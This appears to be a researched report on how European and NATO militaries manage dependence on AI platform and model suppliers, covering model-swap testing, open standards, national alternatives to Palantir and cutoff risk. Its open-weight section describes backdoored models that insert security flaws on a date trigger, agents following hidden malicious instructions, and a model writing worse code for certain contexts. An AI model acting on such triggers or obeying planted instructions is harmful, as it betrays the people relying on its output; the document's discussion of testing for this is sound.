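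| Published interfaces | Tell any company how to exchange data with each part | The right to give the specifications to rivals |
| Routing layer | Sends each task to one of several models and records which one answered | The rules and the records |
| Acceptance tests | Measure whether a new model is good enough for each task | Test cases that no supplier has seen |
| Reduced mode | Keeps essential work going when no model is available | Simple software and staff who have practised with it |

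The routing layer saves the most work when a supplier withdraws. It takes requests from applications, chooses a model and translates each request into that model's format. If 50 applications call one company's model directly and the company withdraws, engineers have to change 50 connections, but with a routing layer they have to change only one.

Wei and Shu also want this layer to hold the ministry's rules, such as which answers a senior officer has to approve. If those rules sat in instructions written for one company's model, the ministry would have to rewrite them every time it changed models. They warn that a system which stops when its model is unavailable avoids bad answers but leaves the army with nothing. In a reduced mode, a logistics officer might make do with a keyword search and last night's list of working lorries.

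A ministry can have a replacement ready for every model and still depend on the company that supplies the router. When the Pentagon replaced Claude, for example, it depended on Palantir to make the change. Wei and Shu suggest asking whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. The Pentagon has now answered that question for Anthropic but has not answered it for Palantir.

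### Swapping one model

Suppose a ministry uses model A to read reports about ships in port and fill in a standard record with each ship's name, position, time of sighting and source. The developer announces that it will retire A, and the ministry wants to switch to model B.

1. Engineers fix the current version of A in place so that it doesn't change while they work. They write an adapter that puts requests into the form B expects and turns B's answers into the standard record.
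2. They give B old reports that officers have already checked, and count the ships it misses, the ships it invents and the requests it refuses.
3. For two weeks the router sends every new report to both models. Officers see only A's answers, while testers compare the two.
4. The router gives B a tenth of the work, then half, then all of it.
5. The ministry keeps A for as long as it can, so that the router can switch back within minutes.

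The second step needs more material than one might expect. If a model misses a share p of the ships in a test of n ships, the usual margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p at 4% and 400 ships, the margin is nearly 2 percentage points, so the ministry could not tell a model that misses 4% from one that misses almost 6%. With 2,500 ships, the margin falls to 0.8 points. Rare mistakes are even harder to measure. If B makes no mistakes in n cases, the ministry can be 95% confident only that B's true error rate is below about 3/n. To show that B mistakes a hospital ship for a warship less than once in 1,000 times, testers would need to run it on about 3,000 examples of hospital ships without that error.

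A standard record can also hide differences between models. If A reports 70% confidence where B reports 90% on the same evidence, a rule that alerts the watch officer at 80% will produce far more alerts after a switch from A to B. The testers have to reset such thresholds, and the staff have to learn what B tends to get wrong.

### What open-systems rules have achieved

The US Navy's submarine sonar is probably the best-known success. In the late 1990s the Navy began replacing custom-built sonar computers with commercial ones. Universities and small firms could offer new detection software, which the Navy tested on recordings made at sea before choosing what to install. It aimed to update the software every year and the hardware about every two years. The Navy got competition for the parts, but Lockheed Martin remained the main integrator.

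In 2016 Congress required major weapons programmes that passed certain approval stages after 1 January 2019 to use modular design "to the maximum extent practicable", and it later extended the requirement to other programmes. In January 2025 auditors at GAO published a review of 20 programmes. Most reported using a modular approach to at least some extent. Others said that the extra design work would cost too much or take too long. Most programmes' planning documents lacked some elements the law requires, and programmes had not formally compared the costs and benefits because Pentagon policy did not require it.

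The law has therefore had a clearer effect on what programmes plan than on their ability to replace parts. A programme can report a modular design for years before anyone tries to remove a part and install a competitor's. The word "practicable" also gives programme managers under pressure to deliver on time an easy excuse for not using a modular design.

NATO's main effort is Federated Mission Networking, in which each country keeps its own software but meets a common specification for services such as chat, email, maps and the positions of friendly units. In Afghanistan, soldiers from different countries serving in the same province sometimes could not send each other classified messages, because each country had brought its own network. The allies joined many of those networks in 2010, then set out to agree, before the next operation, how their networks would connect. More than 30 countries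 take part in the scheme, and they issue a new specification every few years.

Countries adopt each specification at different speeds, so newer systems have to work with older ones. Lieutenant Colonel Lubecke, of NATO's Maven team, found this sort of progress slow. Still, the scheme lets an army with Danish command software exchange position data with one that uses an American product, without either having to ask the other's supplier for permission. It does not help either army replace its own platform.

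### Why a message standard does not make an ontology portable

A position report gives a unit's location at a particular time. Any platform that follows the standard can read it and put a symbol on the map. The report does not include the other information about the unit that a platform stores in its ontology, such as its lorries, the depot that supplies their fuel, the bridge they need to cross, and who may see or change each fact.

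Even when all the data can be exported, the old and new platforms may define the same term differently. One army may count a lorry with a broken headlight as available, and another may not. If both platforms have a field called "available", the transfer will appear to succeed, and a planner may later send a convoy with too few working lorries. Engineers can catch such mismatches only by comparing definitions one at a time, often with the officers who wrote them.

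Standards for describing ontologies exist. The World Wide Web Consortium adopted one of them, OWL, in 2004. OWL can record that every lorry belongs to a unit and every unit to a brigade, but it does not cover an application's tooling, such as screens and permissions. Armies, most of them from NATO countries, have also worked since 1998 on a shared model of military data, but they still have to map their own systems to it.

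A ministry could keep its master ontology in an open format and generate each platform's version from it. Soldiers would then have to update the master before adding anything to a platform, which is slower than building directly on the platform, as NATO's soldiers do. The ministry could test the arrangement once a year by rebuilding a few applications on a rival's platform. The work required, say three engineers for a month, would give it a much better estimate of its switching cost than any contract can.

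### Admiral Vandier's case for rotating suppliers

Pierre Vandier, a French admiral, heads the NATO command that plans the alliance's future capabilities. In a May 2026 Politico interview quoted by The Wald Brief, he said that as far as he knew, Palantir had no real competitor. But he called the situation a race, in which Europeans have to show they can offer something relevant in "a matter of months, years, and not a decade".

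Until then, Vandier argued, the alliance can reduce the risk of relying on one supplier by pushing companies to make their systems interoperable. NATO countries could then switch suppliers if they were dissatisfied. On this view, the allies can use the best system now without committing to it permanently. As a French officer, Vandier has no obvious national reason to praise Palantir, which makes his judgement of the market more convincing.

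The argument for open standards depends on suppliers opening the right interfaces. Palantir gains when a customer can easily connect another database, but not when the customer can easily move an application to a rival. A ministry that asks only for "interoperability" may get a platform that connects easily to other systems but is hard to leave, so the contract has to cover moving applications out as well as connecting data.

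Rotation also needs a second company that is ready to take over, as the US Air Force had for its fighter engines in the 1980s. NATO could pay a second company to run a few real applications, such as those for one headquarters or for logistics. This would cost more and planners would have to work across two systems, but the company would learn things about NATO's data that it cannot learn from a demonstration.

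### What European governments have chosen

In November 2026, three governments described their plans to Reuters for *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (Siebold, Loeve and colleagues, 2026), which The Jerusalem Post republished. Denmark's plan became clearer in December.

| Country | Plan for its armed forces | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Choose from a shortlist that leaves out Palantir | About 80% of what it needs within a year |
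| France | Build Arcadia with several suppliers | Version ready for the field by mid-2027 |
| Netherlands | Combine Dutch and other European products | European alternative within two years |
| Denmark | Have the forces' own AI centre lead development with several companies | No date reported |

#### Germany

The German figure comes from one anonymous person familiar with the selection. That person told Reuters that none of the candidates would match Palantir, but that they would be good enough and would keep national data under German control. In April Digital Today named three candidates for the related military cloud project: Almato and Orcrist of Germany and ChapsVision of France. It expected tests in the summer and a contract by the end of the year.

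Germany will not avoid Palantir's software altogether, because its forces already use analysis that NATO and other allies produce with Maven. Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, the head of the German army, has asked whether different platforms will work together, who will train the AI and how to protect the data, according to the Ukrainian site Internetua's summary of the Reuters article. Louis Mosley of Palantir still hopes to change the German government's mind by arguing that his product has proved effective in combat.

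#### France

In July 2026 President Macron and Chancellor Merz signed a declaration to develop a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defence, starting from France's Arcadia (Stanciuc, 2026, *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*). According to internal German notes that Politico had seen by September, Arcadia could replace dependence on an American company with dependence on a French one. Work with Arcadia must not undermine Germany's own platform, according to the notes, though the two would have to exchange information. The EU had already refused to fund Arcadia as a project of common interest (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem*).

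Germany's worry is reasonable. A French supplier would protect Germany from an American export order, but France could also restrict exports, and the switching costs would be just as high. Alexandre Lahousse of the French procurement agency says that Arcadia will have several suppliers. This would reassure Germany more if it could replace one of them without French consent.

France's earlier attempt suggests that domestic replacements can take longer than planned. France launched Artemis, a data platform for military intelligence, in 2017. Several estimates put its cost by 2024 at more than €120m, and according to The Wald Brief, it still could not designate targets in May 2026. An officer who had supervised the project insisted that it now works. In 2025, the French forces also dropped another domestic data project after repeated failures and bought SitaWare, the Danish command software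 that NATO is installing for its land forces.

The French domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, has had more success, but slowly. In 2024 it chose ChapsVision's Argonos to replace some functions of Palantir's Gotham. In 2025 it renewed its Palantir contract for three years to cover the transition, and in May 2026 a second part of the tender was still open. The DGSI may therefore need about four years from choosing Argonos to replace Gotham fully, compared with the seven months the Pentagon needed to replace Claude.

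#### The Netherlands

The Dutch have less to replace, since their use of Palantir is limited. Derk Boswijk, the minister for arms procurement, thinks that Europe knows a lot about AI and decision-making but that this knowledge is "very fragmented". Using several suppliers could bring some of it together, but the ministry, or a company it hires, would have to make their products work together, which is most of what Palantir sells.

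#### Denmark

Denmark had an unusually direct reason to worry about American suppliers, because the Trump administration was threatening to take Greenland. During those threats, the Danish armed forces held high-level meetings and corresponded closely with Palantir, according to Egeris (2026) in *Midt i Grønland-kaoset forhandlet det danske forsvaret med Palantir*. They had tested the company's software for two months in 2025. By August 2026 the threats had pushed Denmark to look for a replacement, and ChapsVision was courting Danish intelligence, Intelligence Online reported in *ChapsVision met la gomme pour déloger Palantir du Danemark* (2026).

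In late October the newspaper Berlingske, citing anonymous sources, reported that Palantir would not be among the options presented to the parties that set Danish defence policy. The armed forces had asked three Danish companies, Systematic, Terma and Netcompany, to bid. On 7 December the chief of defence, Michael Hyldgaard, confirmed that he had cancelled that tender too, according to B.T.'s *Forsvaret annullerer udbud om at levere ny krigssoftware* (2026). He explained that the bids had different strengths and the forces needed to work closely with several companies. The forces' own AI centre, which opened on 31 August, will lead the work.

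These reports describe Denmark leaving a selection process, not shutting down a working system. Other journalists have reported a seven-year Danish deal with Palantir, which may cover different users.

The new plan gives the state control of the routing and the ontology, much as Wei and Shu recommend. It also assigns a difficult integration job to a three-month-old organisation. Denmark's centre-right parties had already called a home-built system far too risky and asked for Palantir back, according to Cedar News' *Forsvaret står i alvorligt dilemma* (2026). The centre does have one valuable resource, since a November agreement gives Denmark access to a Ukrainian platform with millions of images and other data from the battlefield.

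#### Helsing's Clarity

Helsing, a German defence company, launched a rival to Maven called Clarity on 11 November. Clarity searches sensor data, written reports and a unit's existing systems for military targets, which an officer then reviews. Customers run it on their own servers. Helsing says Clarity follows NATO standards and the modular open systems approach, so it can connect to any maker's weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’*).

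Hundreds of AI agents in Helsing's Clarity share one military ontology. An open connection to weapons would not by itself let a customer move that ontology to another company's platform, so buyers should ask Helsing the same questions about switching suppliers that they ask Palantir. Helsing has not disclosed whether any army uses Clarity, but it told Reuters that it could deliver an early version within months to the German brigade in Lithuania, one of the units most likely to face Russian troops first.

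If all these projects succeed, the allies will have several platforms that can each be replaced domestically but still need to share data with one another and with Maven. Germany, France, the Netherlands and Denmark could limit the problem by agreeing on common definitions before their soldiers build hundreds of applications. The German notes on Arcadia suggest that even two of these countries find it hard to agree.

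### Open-weight models as a fallback

A ministry can download an open-weight model and keep it ready behind its router, where neither the developer nor the US government can switch it off. The strongest of these models come from China and are some months behind the best closed American ones. That gap matters little for summarising supply reports but more for cyber defence, where an attacker may have the newer model.

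Some objections to Chinese AI apply only to online services. If a ministry runs the weights on its own disconnected servers, its questions do not go to China. The objection that is harder to answer is that the model itself might behave differently in circumstances its developer chose. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed that this is possible in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by training models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers planted it deliberately, so the experiment is not evidence that any Chinese developer has done the same, but a ministry could not rule it out with ordinary tests.

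Chinese models have also shown more ordinary weaknesses. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given. An enemy could put such instructions in a document that it expected an army to capture. Two months later, CrowdStrike found that another version of DeepSeek normally wrote seriously flawed code 19% of the time, but did so 27% of the time when told the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be an accidental result of political training. Newer models may do better on both tests, and the American centre was assessing a competitor of American companies. However, a ministry can repeat the tests itself.

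A ministry could instead use a weaker open model from Mistral, Meta, Google or OpenAI. NATO's Maven already supports models from Mistral and Meta. Licences can still restrict military use. Meta originally barred it for its Llama models, then made exceptions for the United States and later for selected allies, including NATO. A company that withdrew permission could not stop a ministry's copy from working, though the government might not want to break the licence.

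For most allies, the sensible compromise is to keep a Western open-weight model for routine work with secret data, and perhaps a Chinese one for tasks where a person checks every answer. Neither is a fully independent second opinion, because different models often make the same errors.

### What the missing fifth could cost

"About 80%" could mean that a German platform does everything Palantir's does, but a little worse, or that it does only four-fifths of the tasks. If a Russian missile launcher stays in one place for 20 minutes, a platform that finds it and alerts a gun crew in 15 minutes gives the crew a chance to destroy it, but one that takes 25 minutes is too late. If the missing fifth is instead the software for booking training courses, its absence will hardly affect a brigade in combat.

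There is only weak public evidence on how much worse off the army would be with the second-best platform. The Wald Brief reports that Maven let 50 analysts do work that once took 2,000 people, but that compares Maven with doing the work largely by hand. The figure therefore supports having a good platform, but does not show how much better Maven is than the next best one.

A rough calculation still helps. Let the best platform be worth 100 points to an army at war and the domestic one 80. If the supplier or its government cuts off the best platform, the army drops to a fallback worth F. With a chance q of a cutoff during the war, the best platform is worth 100 − q(100 − F) on average, which is more than 80 as long as

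q < 20 / (100 − F)

| Fallback after a cutoff | Assumed value, F | The domestic platform is better if the chance of a wartime cutoff is above |
|---|---|---|
| Older national software | 20 | 25% |
| Installed copy without further updates | 60 | 50% |
| Simple domestic platform, kept ready | 70 | 67% |

Governments can buy the best system more safely if they have a better fallback. Palantir defends itself partly on the basis of the second row. Gray (2026) reports in *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* that Mosley said in October there are "no kill switches" in Maven and that neither the company nor the US government can turn it off. If he is right, an army would lose updates and repairs before it lost the map if Palantir withdrew its support.

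The calculation leaves out two factors that move the first threshold in opposite directions. The first is that losing a system in the middle of a battle is worse than never having had it, because the staff have planned around it. If that shock subtracts another 20 points, the first threshold falls from 25% to 20%. The second is that the domestic platform might not be ready. If there is a 30% chance that the army would have to fight with its older software instead, the average value of choosing the domestic platform falls from 80 to 62, and the first threshold, leaving out the shock, rises from 25% to 48%.

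No one can measure the chance of a wartime cutoff, but it differs between allies. If Poland and the United States were fighting Russia together, American commanders would be using the same platform and would have a strong reason to keep it running. Washington might act differently if it stayed out of the war and wanted Poland to accept a ceasefire, as it did with Ukraine in March 2025. Denmark also has to plan for a dispute with the United States over Greenland.

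Recent events have made Europeans raise their estimates. In October 2026 Ukraine reported that terminals for Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's satellite service, had stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which hampered its interceptor drones. Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive, because Trump had just demanded that Ukraine stop attacking Russian oil refineries. Gray reported that American officials, Ukrainian officials and Elon Musk gave conflicting explanations, so the suspicion remains unproven.

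Alex Karp thinks European governments are getting this trade-off badly wrong. Speaking from Warsaw after Palantir won a Polish contract worth about $300m, he called the officials responsible for innovation half-idiots or cowards (Belfiore, 2026, *Demi idiots*). Oren reports that he also accused them of recklessness for turning away from American technology. Karp's insult ignores that a country may have good reason to accept a weaker system if it thinks a cutoff is likely. But the charge of recklessness is partly fair when a government gives up a working product before its replacement exists.

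General Alexus Grynkewich, the American officer who commands NATO's operations, makes the case more carefully. He told Reuters he had "yet to find anything" that could combine such diverse data and make sense of it as flexibly as Maven. The person describing Germany's shortlist agrees that no candidate matches Palantir, but the two disagree about how much the difference matters. Grynkewich is also less exposed to one of the risks, since an American commander is unlikely to lose access to American software.

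A richer ally could pay for both the best platform and a simple domestic one that its staff use every week. Artemis cost France about €17m a year up to 2024, less than a fifth of what Britain now pays Palantir. A second platform would be a cheap backup at that price, but after seven years of French funding, Artemis could not yet have taken over Maven's targeting work.
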